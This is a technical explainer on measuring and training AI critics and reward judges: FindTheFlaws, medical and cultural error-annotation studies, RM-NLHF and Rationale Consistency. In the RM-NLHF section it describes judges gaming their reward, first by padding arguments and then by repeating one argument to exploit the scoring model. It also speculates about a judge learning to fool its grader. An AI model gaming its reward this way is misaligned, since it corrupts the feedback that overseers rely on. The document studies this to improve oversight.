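Precision is the share of solutions the judge called correct that are correct, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the judge called correct. The score depends on what share of the solutions in a dataset are correct. A judge that called everything correct would get 0.44 on Adversarial MedQA, where most solutions are flawed, 0.67 on GPQA Diamond Plus, and 0.81 on the surgery sentences. The best model's 0.799 on GPQA Diamond Plus is therefore weaker than it looks.

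In medicine, a clinician working alone scored 0.548 on verdicts, not far above the 0.44 for calling every solution correct, and named the recorded error in about a third of flawed solutions. Almost every model did better on both tasks. But several clinicians contributed to the answer key, and Recchia and colleagues say that a panel might have done better than one person. In surgery, a majority vote of three clinicians scored about the same as the best model, although the clinicians' score rests on only 39 flawed sentences. In Lojban, only o3 did about as well as a human expert.

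The hardest test uses arguments about code that reach the right conclusion for a bad reason. An equivalent argument about the £96 answer would be that it is wrong because 20% of 80 isn't 16. The answer is wrong, but 20% of 80 is 16, so the error lies elsewhere. The best model identified what was wrong with such arguments 40.1% of the time, and the human baseline was 26.4%. (The paper prints a confidence interval of 0.741 to 0.867 beside the model's 0.401, which must be a misprint.) Recchia and colleagues examined the failures and found that both models and people often missed subtle errors in arguments that reached the right conclusion.

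This suggests that a model would struggle to catch spurious correctness by reading a judge's reasons, since the task is nearly the same. A reference explanation should make it easier, because the meta-judge then only has to compare two descriptions. But the human score may also be low because programmers often disagree about what is wrong with these arguments, in which case some arguments may not have a single right description for a critic to find.

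### GPT-4o knows that, but not what

On GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude Opus 4 were about equally good at telling correct solutions from flawed ones. When they had to identify the error, o3-mini and Claude Opus 4 still did well, but GPT-4o did worse than both. Comparing only their verdicts would not have revealed this difference.

The evidence for the gap is that models with similar verdicts differ in how often they can name the error. Subtracting one score from the other doesn't measure the gap, because an F1 score and a percentage are on different scales. Saunders and colleagues had to infer a similar gap from which answers each method selected, whereas here the researchers could compare each critique with a record of the error.

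GPT-4o may have detected that something was wrong without being able to locate it. It may also have guessed, since half of the solutions in this dataset are flawed, or identified a later consequence of the mistake when the grader was looking for the first error. The scores don't distinguish between these cases.

Model rankings also change with the subject. Claude models were strong at naming errors in the law questions, where GPT-4o and o3-mini did very poorly, while o3 led on most of the medical, science and programming tasks. The order of o3-mini and Claude Opus 4 reversed between coding and science. A critic that explains errors well in one field therefore needs to be tested separately in others.

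These models are all old now, and nobody appears to have published a rerun with models from 2026. The closest newer results come from datasets in which other people described the errors, such as *JuICE* (2026), which tests whether models can find cultural mistakes.

### Two experts, two first errors

The two starred baselines in the table give a reason for caution about treating the expert's description as the right answer, as this section has done so far. Recchia and colleagues gave o3 the correct and flawed solutions side by side and asked it to describe the first error. Its description matched the recorded one in 90.5% of the theorem problems but only 78.5% of the science problems.

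Some of the mismatches may be o3's mistakes. But the researchers also attribute mismatches to ambiguity about where an error is, which remains even when the right answer is known. Suppose a student writes "the discount is 20%, so we need 20% of the price", then "20% of 80 is 16", then "the coat cost £96". One teacher might say that the first line is already wrong because it doesn't specify which price. Another might accept that line and put the first error in the second. A critic that picks one teacher's line will be marked wrong if the answer key uses the other's.

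The best model found the recorded first error in 69.1% of the science problems without seeing the correct solution. If a reader who has the solution gets 78.5%, much of the gap between the model's score and 100% may not reflect its ability as a critic.

The problem is worse when quality is a matter of taste. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) uses critiques from an online forum where photographers ask for advice, and notes that competent critics routinely disagree about the same photograph. The study therefore keeps only photographs with at least three critiques and compares a model with the spread of human opinion. One careful explanation may be enough for a mathematics problem, but scoring a model against one person's critique of a photograph or a story partly measures whether the model shares that person's preferences.

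### Errors that annotators miss

Experts can also fail to notice an error. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied how often this happens with chatbots' answers to medical questions. Eight medical professionals, six students in medical training and six AI researchers checked 541 answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, section by section. Most answers had at least two annotators. Among the 1,741 sections with more than one annotator, there were only six in which everyone found an error.

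The researchers then had GPT-5 look for errors in the same sections, and sent 834 of them to adjudicators. In nearly all of these, the annotators had disagreed (402) or only GPT-5 had reported an error (389). General practitioners found errors in 692 of the 834. A separate group of fact-checkers, who had to look for published evidence, found errors in 596.

A first-pass annotator had caught only about one error in five, according to these decisions. GPT-5 had caught 71% of the errors according to the doctors and 80% according to the fact-checkers. Those figures overstate GPT-5's performance because its reports influenced which sections the adjudicators saw. Fresh runs of GPT-5 that did not affect the selection typically caught 67% and 74%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 59% and 65%.

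By the doctors' count, the annotators who were medical professionals caught 12% of the errors, the students 22% and the AI researchers 37%. The groups checked different sections, so these rates aren't strictly comparable. Cecil and Freedman suggest that the professionals may have relied on what they already knew, whereas the other two groups had to find at least one source for each answer.

An incomplete answer key can make a good critic score badly. When the researchers accepted only errors that all the annotators had marked, 2% of GPT-5's reports counted as correct. The figure was 90% when they added the doctors' decisions.

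Cecil and Freedman found a similar pattern in MedExpert, another team's dataset, in which experts had marked errors in chatbots' answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Medical adjudicators reviewed 65 sections in which GPT-5 had reported an error and the experts had marked none, and found an error in 51 (78%). They also reviewed 59 sections in which the experts had marked an error that GPT-5 did not report, and upheld the experts' label in only 32 (54%). Training a critic on the original labels would have penalised it for reporting errors in the 51 sections where the adjudicators found them.

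The 78% applies only to disputed sections, so it doesn't directly measure how many errors the whole dataset contains. The adjudicators also used a broader definition of an error than MedExpert's annotators had. Some of the 51 are trivial, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, a test that takes fluid from around a fetus. Others could matter a great deal, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after the test.

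The adjudicators' decisions also call for some caution. In the main study, the doctors found an error 65% of the time at first, and another 20% of the time after reading comments by the annotators and GPT-5. Some of those comments probably supplied facts the doctors lacked, but a convincing mistaken comment could also have persuaded them that there was an error. When two doctors judged the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. Cecil and Freedman treat adjudication as another source of evidence rather than as the final truth.

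### Two rounds of checking in JuICE

*JuICE* includes a second opinion in the process of building its dataset. It contains 1,050 answers to everyday requests, such as writing a story or giving advice, set in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. The 44 annotators are native speakers who have spent at least half their lives in the country concerned. This gives them the local knowledge the task requires, though they aren't professional experts. In one error they explain, a story set in Indonesia treats the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace, but many Indonesian readers would connect it with funerals and spirits.

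In the first round, two human annotators and two models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, independently marked and explained errors in each answer. In the second round, each annotator checked the errors marked by the other annotator and by both models. An error stayed in the dataset only if every annotator who checked it agreed, which left 7,470 errors.

Agreement was higher for the models' findings than for people's in all seven combinations of country and language. Across these combinations, the checkers agreed with 64% to 87% of the errors that the other person had marked, 84% to 91% of Gemini's and 86% to 93% of GPT-5.1's. More of the models' findings were errors that are easy to confirm, such as wrong facts and misused words, so the higher agreement doesn't show that the models were better critics. Of the errors that people found, 46.5% were subtler, such as a false connotation or missing context,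 compared with 39.1% for Gemini and 24.0% for GPT-5.1. Requiring full agreement is likely to remove more of the subtle errors than the plain ones.

*JuICE* is stricter than the medical study about what counts as an error. Cecil and Freedman sent disagreements to new people and so recovered many errors that the first annotators had missed. The second round in *JuICE* mainly removes doubtful findings, while the two models supply findings that people overlooked, so the resulting list is cleaner but incomplete.

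The researchers used the finished list to test models available in spring 2026. A model had to mark the words that contained an error, and got credit if its selection overlapped sufficiently with the recorded one:

overlap = words in both selections / words in either selection

The overlap threshold for credit was 0.2. If the record marks five words and the model marks ten that include all five, the overlap is 0.5 and the model gets credit. This checks whether the model found the error, not whether it understood why it is an error, although the researchers chose the threshold because its results agreed best with those of a model that also compared the reasons.

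Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best F1 score for finding errors, 0.51, with GPT-5.5 just behind. More of Claude Opus 4.7's reports were right (55%, compared with Gemini's 46%), but it found only 36% of the errors, while Gemini found 55%. No model caught more than 48% of the errors that human annotators had found. The models were worst at noticing that something important was missing, and the best ones found between 19% and 31% of such errors.

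Explanations and examples helped a little. When the researchers gave Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, definitions of each type of error and worked examples from the dataset, it found 38.5% of the errors instead of 34.0%. The gain was larger on subtle errors, but more of its reports were wrong, so its F1 score rose only from 0.431 to 0.441. When all the examples showed plain errors, it got worse at most of the subtle cultural categories. A critic seems to look for the kinds of error it has been shown. CriticGPT, for example, left out errors that contractors rarely inserted.

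### A test set, so far

Recchia and colleagues built FindTheFlaws for testing. Modulo Research, which hosts it, says it should help researchers find methods that let weak models spot subtle errors by stronger ones. Modulo Research also says that some of the datasets, but not all, may suit process-oriented learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its reasoning as well as its final answer. Nobody appears to have published a critic trained on any of the datasets.

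FindTheFlaws is small compared with the roughly 7,300 altered problems used to train CriticGPT. It has about 2,650 solutions and arguments, many of them correct. Training a critic on FindTheFlaws would also spoil it as a test, since the critic could remember the experts' descriptions.

FindTheFlaws remains useful as a test even where models beat the experts, for example in sandwiching experiments that use a weak model as the judge. On several tasks, Llama 3.3 70B scored lowest, at least one other model did clearly better, and the best model or the human expert did better still. Researchers can therefore use the same results to choose both a judge and a model to supervise. The published scores are for models working alone, whereas *Confirmation bias* (2025), which Recchia also worked on, tests people who consult a model.

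Recchia and colleagues say that the field will need harder problems as models improve. *FLAWS* (2025) offers one way to get them, by having models insert errors into recent machine-learning papers. This is easy to repeat with newer papers and stronger models, but the inserted errors may not resemble natural ones. *CoBG* uses natural complaints instead. It trains a critic of board-game rulebooks on players' reviews, then tests it on about 1,000 faults that players described in games left out of the training data. Experienced players checked each fault against the original reviews.

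## RM-NLHF: rewarding a judge for naming the faults that people named

FindTheFlaws is mainly a test set, but Wang and colleagues at Alibaba have trained judges on a much larger collection of human explanations. Their method, reward modeling from natural language human feedback (RM-NLHF), rewards a judge for choosing the better of two answers and adds a bonus if the judge's main reasons match those that people gave. The paper came out in January 2026 and appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML later that year.

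### What the HelpSteer3 annotators wrote

The human reasons come from HelpSteer3, a public Nvidia dataset that several later studies also use. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons. Each pairs a request from public chatbot logs with two answers by different models. Three to five annotators decided which answer was better and by how much, then justified the choice in one or two sentences.

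More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Nvidia required a relevant degree for the science and mathematics questions, work experience in software engineering for the coding questions, and fluency for the questions in other languages. It had none of these requirements for general questions, which make up 46% of the dataset, so only about half of the reasons come from people chosen for special knowledge. Annotators could search the web but could not use language models.

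These reasons justify a choice between two answers and do not always diagnose a failure. The first sentence of each reason had to follow a template such as "Response 1 is slightly better than Response 2", and the rest could praise the winner without mentioning a fault in the loser. Nvidia searched the reasons for keywords and found words about correctness in 49.4% of them, words about clarity and structure in 49.5%, and words about length or detail in 31.2%. For science and mathematics, 62.4% mentioned correctness. The search counted "accurate" and "inaccurate" together, so it doesn't show how many reasons point out an error.

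HelpSteer3 also has longer texts that come closer to a diagnosis. In *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), annotators wrote two to ten sentences on how helpful each answer was, covering both strengths and faults. RM-NLHF cites the comparison dataset, so its "human critiques" are presumably the short reasons, which average 215 characters.

Nvidia kept the three annotations of each comparison that agreed most about the strength of the preference, and dropped the comparison if those three still disagreed widely. Its researchers had found that outliers tended to be mistaken. The filter probably removes many bad reasons, but it could also remove the annotation of the only person who noticed an error. Annotators in Cecil and Freedman's medical study missed most errors, so an annotator who disagrees with the others may well be right.

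When Nvidia trained its own judges on this data, it left out the written reasons. The reward depended only on how closely the judge's scores and ranking matched people's. A scalar reward model that Nvidia trained on the English comparisons also learned to favor longer answers. In a test, it chose the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was long.

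### How often the judge's reasons differ from people's

Wang and colleagues first measured how often existing judges reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. They had several models judge comparisons from the validation set of Nvidia's HelpSteer3. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared each model's critique with the human-written one.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge correctly picks the first of two answers, but its critique is that both are accurate and the first is better structured. The human critique is that the second answer is historically wrong because it attributes the revolution mainly to Louis XVI's weakness.

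A 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, a judge trained by rewarding correct verdicts, gave flawed critiques for 44.24% of its correct verdicts. The figure was 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's summary gives a range of 20% to 30%, which is too low for two of these three models. In a similar check on mathematics problems, correct answers almost never came with invalid solutions.

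RM-R1 looks much better when only its verdicts are scored. *RM-R1* (2025) reports that the same 7-billion-parameter judge scored 72.4% on RM-Bench, which includes answers with small planted errors. A well-known scalar model of similar size scored 70.1%.

However, a critique counts as "flawed" here if its main arguments did not sufficiently match the human text, and that text may leave out real errors. Gemini also graded its own critiques, and may have accepted its own wording as a match more readily than another model's. The 44% is therefore best read as a rate of disagreement with people's reasons, and the share of critiques that are actually wrong could be much lower.

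### Three ways to score a critique

To use critiques in training, the researchers needed an automatic way to tell good ones from bad. They labelled 49 critiques of HelpSteer3 comparisons by hand as correct or incorrect, then tested how often three methods agreed with the labels.

In the first method, a model assesses whether the judge's critique is accurate without seeing the human critique. In the second, the model lists all the arguments in both critiques and measures how much the lists overlap. The third does the same but counts only core arguments, those strong enough to justify the choice on their own.

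| Model that scores the critique | No human critique | Overlap of all arguments | Overlap of core arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5% | 85.7% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.0% | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.5% | 75.5% | 73.5% |

All three models did much better with the human critique to compare against. Without it, GPT-4o mini did so badly that reversing all its decisions would have given 73.5%. It may have accepted nearly every critique that sounded reasonable.

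Wang and colleagues chose GPT-5 mini with core arguments because Gemini costs more than seven times as much per token. They based the choice on only 49 examples. GPT-5 mini was right about 42 of them, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 93%. At the measured accuracy of 86%, it gives the wrong signal for about one critique in seven.

### F1 between arguments

The overlap score is an F1 score, like the one for verdicts in FindTheFlaws, but here it compares lists of arguments. Precision is the share of the judge's core arguments that also appear in the human critique. Recall is the share of the human core arguments that the judge also makes. To match, two arguments must make the same point about the same answer, so praise for the detail in one answer doesn't match praise for the detail in the other.

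Suppose the human critique has three core arguments and the judge's has four, of which two are shared:

precision = 2/4 = 0.50

recall = 2/3 ≈ 0.67

F1 = 2 × 0.50 × 0.67 / (0.50 + 0.67) ≈ 0.57

The judge gets the bonus if F1 is above 0.5, so this critique earns it. If the judge had added a fifth argument that the annotator didn't mention, F1 would have been exactly 0.5 and the judge would not have received the bonus, even if the extra argument was sound.

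If the human critique names a fatal error, such as a critical factual mistake or a harmful statement, the scoring instructions count that as the only human argument. This stops a judge from earning the bonus with minor points while missing the reason the answer failed. But it also tightens the limit on extra arguments. A judge that names the fatal error and one other core argument gets an F1 of 0.67, while a judge that names two others gets 0.5 and no bonus.

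### The reward and the outcome gate

The full reward for one output of the judge is:

- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right but the core arguments don't match
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and the core arguments match

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and Wang and colleagues do not report the value they used. They train the judge with GRPO, sampling eight outputs for each comparison.

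The bonus lets the judge learn from comparisons it already judges reliably. Suppose it produces four outputs, all with the right verdict, and two of the critiques match the human one. If λ is 0.5, the rewards are 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 1, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The advantages would be the same if λ were 0.1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The size of λ therefore matters only when some outputs have the wrong verdict or bad formatting.

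The two critiques that don't match get an advantage of −1 even though their verdicts are right, so training can also discourage the judge from naming a real fault that the annotator left out.

The second line of the list is the outcome gate, which the paper calls outcome regularization. A judge gets no bonus for its critique when its verdict is wrong, however well the critique seems to match the human one. Wang and colleagues justify the gate with their first experiment, in which wrong verdicts almost never came with critiques that matched the human ones. If a critique seems to match despite a wrong verdict, the match is therefore probably a scoring mistake, and rewarding it would teach the judge something false.

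They also trained a 7-billion-parameter judge without the gate. At first its critiques grew more similar to the human ones as quickly as the gated judge's did, but later the similarity levelled off or fell. Its verdicts were on average 0.6 percentage points less accurate than the gated judge's over seven tests. The paper calls this a substantial decrease, which fits the training curves better than the final scores. On two of the seven tests, the judge without the gate did slightly better.

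A later judge uses a stricter gate. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, train partly on HelpSteer3 and multiply the two rewards:

reward = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) × share of reference points matched

A right verdict with no matching argument still receives a reward of 1 in RM-NLHF, but in RightDiff it receives nothing, the same as a wrong verdict. This removes any reward for a lucky guess, but it makes the judge depend more on the reference. RightDiff's references are also less directly human, because a large Qwen model writes them and the researchers keep those whose verdict agrees with the dataset's label.

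### How the judges gamed the score

Wang and colleagues first rewarded recall alone. The judge learned to make as many arguments as it could, because an extra argument might match a point in the human critique and could not lower the reward. Its reward rose during training while its test scores fell.

F1 discourages a judge from listing many arguments just to raise its recall. A judge that makes 20 core arguments and covers all three human ones has a recall of 1, but its precision is only 0.15 and its F1 is 0.26. OpenAI used CriticGPT's length bonus to manage a similar trade-off.

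With F1, the problem returned in another form. After enough training, the judge kept repeating the same argument. Its outputs became extremely long, and the critique reward rose while the reward for correct verdicts fell. The scoring model had apparently been giving credit for the repetitions, so Wang and colleagues changed its instructions to make it check for repeated points first and give a score of zero if it finds any.

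Chen and colleagues kept a recall-like score in *RightDiff* but blocked the same tricks differently. If the reference has three points, only the judge's first three claims count, so adding more doesn't raise the score. Each claim can match at most one reference point, so a single vague statement can't cover several.

All these repairs deal with tricks that somebody has already noticed. The two failures in RM-NLHF were easy to spot because the outputs got longer and the verdicts got worse. A judge would be much harder to catch if it learned to write in a way GPT-5 mini tends to accept without its outputs getting longer or its verdicts getting worse.

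### Predicting the bonus where nobody wrote a reason

Of the 164,062 comparisons used to train the main RM-NLHF judges, only 36,255 included reasons written by people, and these came from HelpSteer3. The other 78% had verdicts without reasons and came from datasets on subjects such as mathematics, code and safety.

Wang and colleagues tried the simplest solution, which is to give the bonus where a human critique exists and reward only the verdict elsewhere. They split HelpSteer3 in half and hid the human critiques in one half. The result was worse than rewarding only verdicts throughout. They blame conflicting rewards, since the judge's reasons affect its reward on one half of the data but not on the other.

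Averaged over seven tests, a 7-billion-parameter judge trained this way was right 53.5% of the time, compared with 52.1% before training and 55.8% for the best version of the full method. The effect is less dramatic than the researchers' word "catastrophic" suggests. The conflict is a plausible explanation, but they did not test it separately.

Their solution is the MetaRM, a second model that predicts the reward for a critique when there is no human text to compare it with. It is a copy of the judge with a new final layer that outputs a number. It reads the question, both answers and the critique, and learns from HelpSteer3 to predict the total reward, which runs from 0 to 1 + λ. On the other datasets, the reward for a right verdict is

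1 + max(0, MetaRM's prediction − 1)

When the judge's verdict is known to be right and the MetaRM predicts 1.3, the judge receives 1.3. If the MetaRM predicts 0.8, the judge still receives 1 because its verdict is right. A wrong verdict earns 0 whatever the MetaRM predicts, so the outcome gate applies here too.

The MetaRM first trains on critiques that the untrained judge wrote for HelpSteer3. As the judge learns, its critiques change, and the MetaRM has to score text unlike anything it has seen. Its agreement with Gemini's scores fell steadily when the researchers left it fixed. They therefore update it at every step of the judge's training:

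1. The judge writes critiques for comparisons with human reasons and for comparisons without them.
2. GPT-5 mini scores the first group against the human reasons.
3. The MetaRM trains on those scores.
4. The updated MetaRM scores the second group.
5. The judge trains on both groups.

With these updates, the MetaRM's accuracy stayed high. With half the human critiques hidden, the judge did about as well as one that had human critiques for every comparison. Wang and colleagues caution that this result may not hold when the remaining data differs from HelpSteer3.

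The updates raised the average accuracy of a Qwen-based judge from 54.9% to 55.5%, and that of a Llama-based judge from 62.7% to 63.6%. Updating the MetaRM too aggressively reduced the Qwen judge's average to 54.1%.

The researchers also tried using the MetaRM's prediction as the whole reward on the second group, ignoring the known verdicts. This gave the best Qwen judge, which reached 55.8%. But a predicted reward can evidently go badly wrong when it is used without verdicts. The Llama judge fell to 61.4%, and on one test, RewardBench 2, it dropped from 52.0% to 35.6%.

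### A smaller gain than the printed average suggests

For the main results, Wang and colleagues trained judges with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on the full dataset and tested them on seven benchmarks. They chose benchmarks released no more than a month before the base models, to reduce the chance that the models had already seen the answers.

The paper prints an average of 64.8% for the 7-billion-parameter judge. But its seven listed scores average 63.4%. The averages for the other versions agree with their listed scores, apart from rounding:

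| Version of the 7-billion-parameter judge | Printed average | Average of the seven scores |
|---|---|---|
| Full RM-NLHF | 64.8% | 63.4% |
| Reward for verdicts only | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| No outcome gate | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| MetaRM also trained on data without human reasons | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The critique reward therefore improves verdicts by about 1.9 percentage points, not the 3.2 that the printed averages imply. The gains on the seven benchmarks range from 0.4 points on a creative writing test to 3.2 on RewardBench 2. The last row changes from a clear loss to a near tie. In that version, the researchers gave the MetaRM rough training targets for the other datasets, based only on whether the verdict was right, which made little difference.

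The comparison with other teams' judges exaggerates the benefit of the human reasons. RM-R1, built on the same 7-billion-parameter model, averaged 57.6%, almost six points below RM-NLHF. But Wang and colleagues' own judge reached 61.6% when they rewarded only its verdicts, so about four of those six points must come from other differences, such as the training data, and only the remaining two from the human reasons.

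The larger judge averaged 73.0%, compared with 70.4% for RM-R1 at the same size, 72.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 74.6% for GPT-5. The paper doesn't include a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on verdicts alone, so it's unclear how much of the larger judge's lead comes from the critique reward.

A gain of 1.9 points is small enough to depend on the base model and the details of training. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) reran the method with two other base models, and it beat verdict-only training by 0.3 points on one and lost by 0.2 on the other.

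### Whether the critiques themselves improved

RM-NLHF is meant to improve a judge's reasons, so the case for it doesn't depend only on verdicts. Wang and colleagues found that the trained judges paired correct verdicts with flawed critiques much less often than other judges of similar size. This was expected, because the judges were trained on nearly the same measure. The comparisons also came from the same dataset, with the same kind of annotators.

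The judge's critiques also used more varied wording. On the validation set, they contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the version trained only on verdicts. The judge used "incorrect", "unusable" and "unrelated" more often, and "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful" less often. The verdict-only judge seems to have repeated a few phrases of general praise that would fit almost any good answer. However, harsher wording doesn't make a critique accurate, and a judge could learn to call answers unusable simply because annotators do.

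A better test is whether the critiques help fix an answer. The researchers had RM-NLHF pick the two best answers to each problem, then had each judge write a critique of both. They told Gemini 2.5 Pro to combine the two answers into a new one, changing only what the critique called for.

| Critiques written by | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Programming (HumanEval+) | Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) |
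|---|---|---|---|
| Judge trained on verdicts only | 67.0% | 82.3% | 6.6% |
| RM-NLHF | 68.4% | 87.2% | 7.0% |

RM-NLHF selected the starting answers in both rows, so the difference should come from the critiques. The mathematics and programming tasks also have objective answers, which makes this the paper's strongest evidence that the critiques became more accurate. Gemini is far more capable than the judges and might have corrected some errors on its own despite the instructions, but it could have done so in both conditions.

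### Choosing answers and training a policy

The researchers also used the judges to pick the best of several answers, a technique called best-of-N. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the answers, and the judge compared them in a tournament. With eight answers to choose from, the results were:

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 62.9% | 77.1% | 3.4% |
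| Best of eight, verdict-only judge | 66.0% | 75.0% | 4.3% |
| Best of eight, RM-NLHF | 67.6% | 86.0% | 4.6% |

The verdict-only judge made the programming results worse than taking a single answer, and its choices got worse as the number of answers grew from two to eight. With more answers, one of them is more likely to have whatever superficial quality the judge prefers. RM-NLHF's choices improved as the number grew. Its advantage isn't quite as consistent as the paper claims, since the verdict-only judge did slightly better on Arena-Hard with two and four answers.

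The last experiment comes closest to the purpose of a reward model, which is to train a policy. Wang and colleagues trained two copies of the same 7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps on requests from HelpSteer3, one with rewards from RM-NLHF and the other with rewards from the verdict-only judge. Both judges can only compare answers in pairs, so they ran a double-elimination tournament among the policy's answers to each request and converted the placings into scores.

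Four other language models then compared the two policies' answers on Arena-Hard. On average, they preferred the RM-NLHF policy's answer in 52.33% of comparisons and the other policy's in 39.41%, and the rest were ties. All four favoured the RM-NLHF policy, but by very different margins. Gemini 3 Pro preferred it by 57.7% to 34.4%, and Qwen3 Max by 49.5% to 44.0%. The RM-NLHF policy also wrote shorter answers, so a preference for longer answers can't explain its lead.

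One policy led the other by 13 points, though the judge's verdicts improved by only 1.9 points. This fits Lai and colleagues' point that judges with similar accuracy can produce very different policies. But the answers were compared by models rather than people, and those models may share some of the trained judge's preferences.

### Costs and limits

If scoring runs alongside the judge's writing, each training step takes 26% longer for the 7-billion-parameter judge and 17% longer for the larger one. Calling GPT-5 mini for every critique of a HelpSteer3 comparison also costs money. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger judge could do this scoring itself. That would save money, but the judge would be grading its own critiques and could learn to exploit its own scoring mistakes.

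The human reasons are harder to replace. Wang and colleagues warn that HelpSteer3's critiques may not transfer to people from other regions or cultures, whose preferences may differ. They also acknowledge that human critiques may not be necessary, and leave that question to further research.

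## Rationale Consistency: checking a judge's reasons against a list of human reasons

In RM-NLHF, a model picks out the arguments in two whole critiques and looks for overlap. Wang, Liu and colleagues, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, published a stricter method in February 2026. They turn the human text into a fixed list of separate reasons, then count how many of those reasons a judge finds. They call this measure Rationale Consistency and use it to test existing models and train new judges.

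### From free text to a list of faults

The human reasons come from HelpSteer3. For the test set, the researchers took 250 comparisons from each of four areas: general requests, code, science and mathematics, and languages other than English. GPT-5 rewrote the annotators' comments on each comparison as a list in which every entry had to describe a specific problem in one of the answers. It merged duplicates and dropped praise, vague remarks and points on which the annotators contradicted each other. It could use the answers to make a vague remark more concrete, but it couldn't add criticisms of its own.

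In one comparison, a user insists that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted Margaret Thatcher had hypnotised him. One answer says the user may be thinking of Geoffrey Howe, who "may have" described himself as mesmerised. Three annotators' comments on this answer became three entries in the list of reasons: it gives no evidence for the remark about Howe, it doesn't directly refute the claim about hypnosis, and it includes an irrelevant discussion of metaphor.

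The researchers read 93 of the lists and found that they faithfully reflected the original comments. They kept only comparisons whose lists had three to seven entries, because they had noticed that shorter and longer lists often came from poor feedback. The average list has 4.37 entries. This rule also removes comparisons decided by a single error. The £96 coat answer has only one fault, so even a perfect explanation of it would be too short to include.

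### One match for each reason

The judge must list its own reasons, starting with the most important, before it gives a verdict. The meta-judge then scores how well each of the judge's reasons matches a human reason, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. A full match must identify the same fault as the human reason and use the same key evidence. A reason that calls an answer illogical without saying where the logic fails scores 0.

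As in RightDiff, each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason. Suppose the human list says that an advert is too long, leaves out the product's name and uses unsuitable hashtags. If the judge writes "the advert doesn't meet the brief", that reason could apply to all three. Without this rule, a lenient meta-judge might give it 0.25 for each, or 0.75 in total. One-to-one matching limits it to 0.25.

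The score for a comparison uses whichever set of one-to-one matches gives the highest total:

Rationale Consistency = average of (highest total match score / number of human reasons)

For example, suppose the judge's reason X scores 1 against the first human reason and 0.75 against the second, while its reason Y scores 0.75 against the first and 0 against the second. Pairing X with the first and Y with the second gives a total of 1, but swapping them gives 1.5. If the human list has three entries, the score is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. The published prompt asks the meta-judge only for the best match to each human reason, so it is unclear how the researchers find the best overall pairing when two human reasons share a best match.

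The score is a form of recall, so a judge could raise it by listing more reasons. To prevent this, the test allows every judge the same number of reasons, such as five. A judge with five reasons can't fully match a human list of six or seven.

### Two judges of an advert

The paper's main example is a request for adverts for something called Tips, with the message "play your game in advance to relieve stress" and a "count limit 100". The annotators preferred answer B, and their list has four entries:

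1. Answer A never mentions the name Tips.
2. Answer A uses hashtags, which don't suit an advert.
3. Answer A goes over 100 characters.
4. Answer B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 both chose B. o3-mini's reasons included B's "Under 100 Characters" label, its emoji and the clear separation of its options. o3-mini accepted the label and didn't check the length of A's adverts, so it recovered none of the four human reasons. The larger model, o3, gave as reasons that A breaks the limit and omits the name, and that B drops the "in advance" wording. It recovered three of the four, missing only the hashtags.

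The human list is also open to dispute. The user wrote "count limit 100" without saying what to count. Answer A has about 65 words, so it would comply with a 100-word limit. A judge that read the request that way would lose credit for the third reason, although its reading is defensible.

### Nineteen models and a ceiling near 0.4

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested 19 recent models on the 1,000 comparisons. Models with more accurate verdicts generally had higher Rationale Consistency, but there were large exceptions. For example, o3-mini's verdicts were about as accurate as o3's, but its consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash also had lower consistency than Gemini 3 Pro despite similar accuracy. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro all had higher consistency than weaker models whose verdicts were similarly accurate.

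The paper calls this pattern "deceptive alignment", citing Hubinger and colleagues and Carlsmith. They use the term much more narrowly, for a model that has its own goals and strategically behaves well in training so that its developers won't change those goals. The Qwen experiments don't test for goals or strategy. When o3-mini fails to count characters but still picks the right advert, it shows spurious correctness.

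The best models scored only around 0.4. The researchers conclude that language models can't yet reliably replace people in writing reasons, and that human annotation will remain necessary for the foreseeable future. But the study doesn't report how well one person's reasons would match the list. Each list combines comments from several annotators, who may have noticed different things, so a careful person working alone might also score well below 1. Without that comparison, the scores are useful for ranking models but are weak evidence of how far they fall short of a human judge.

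Replacing the meta-judge, Qwen3 Plus, with the stronger DeepSeek-R1 barely changed the scores (R² = 0.983, with a typical difference of 0.006). This supports the ranking and makes it unlikely that the results depend on one model's quirks, though both models could make the same mistakes. A stronger check would compare the models' matches with matches made by people.

For the other check, a different group of annotators wrote reasons for 350 pairs of creative texts, and the researchers kept the 207 pairs on which the annotators agreed. The models ranked in a similar order (rank correlation 0.85), but Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved up to first place. The annotators had instructions to judge the quality of the writing, not its factual accuracy. But in one published example, their main complaint is that a science article mistakes Oz, the name of a laser device, for a professor.

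### A reward for putting the right reasons first

To train judges, the researchers made similar lists for all of HelpSteer3 and used GRPO with eight outputs per comparison. The reward is

average precision × (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0)

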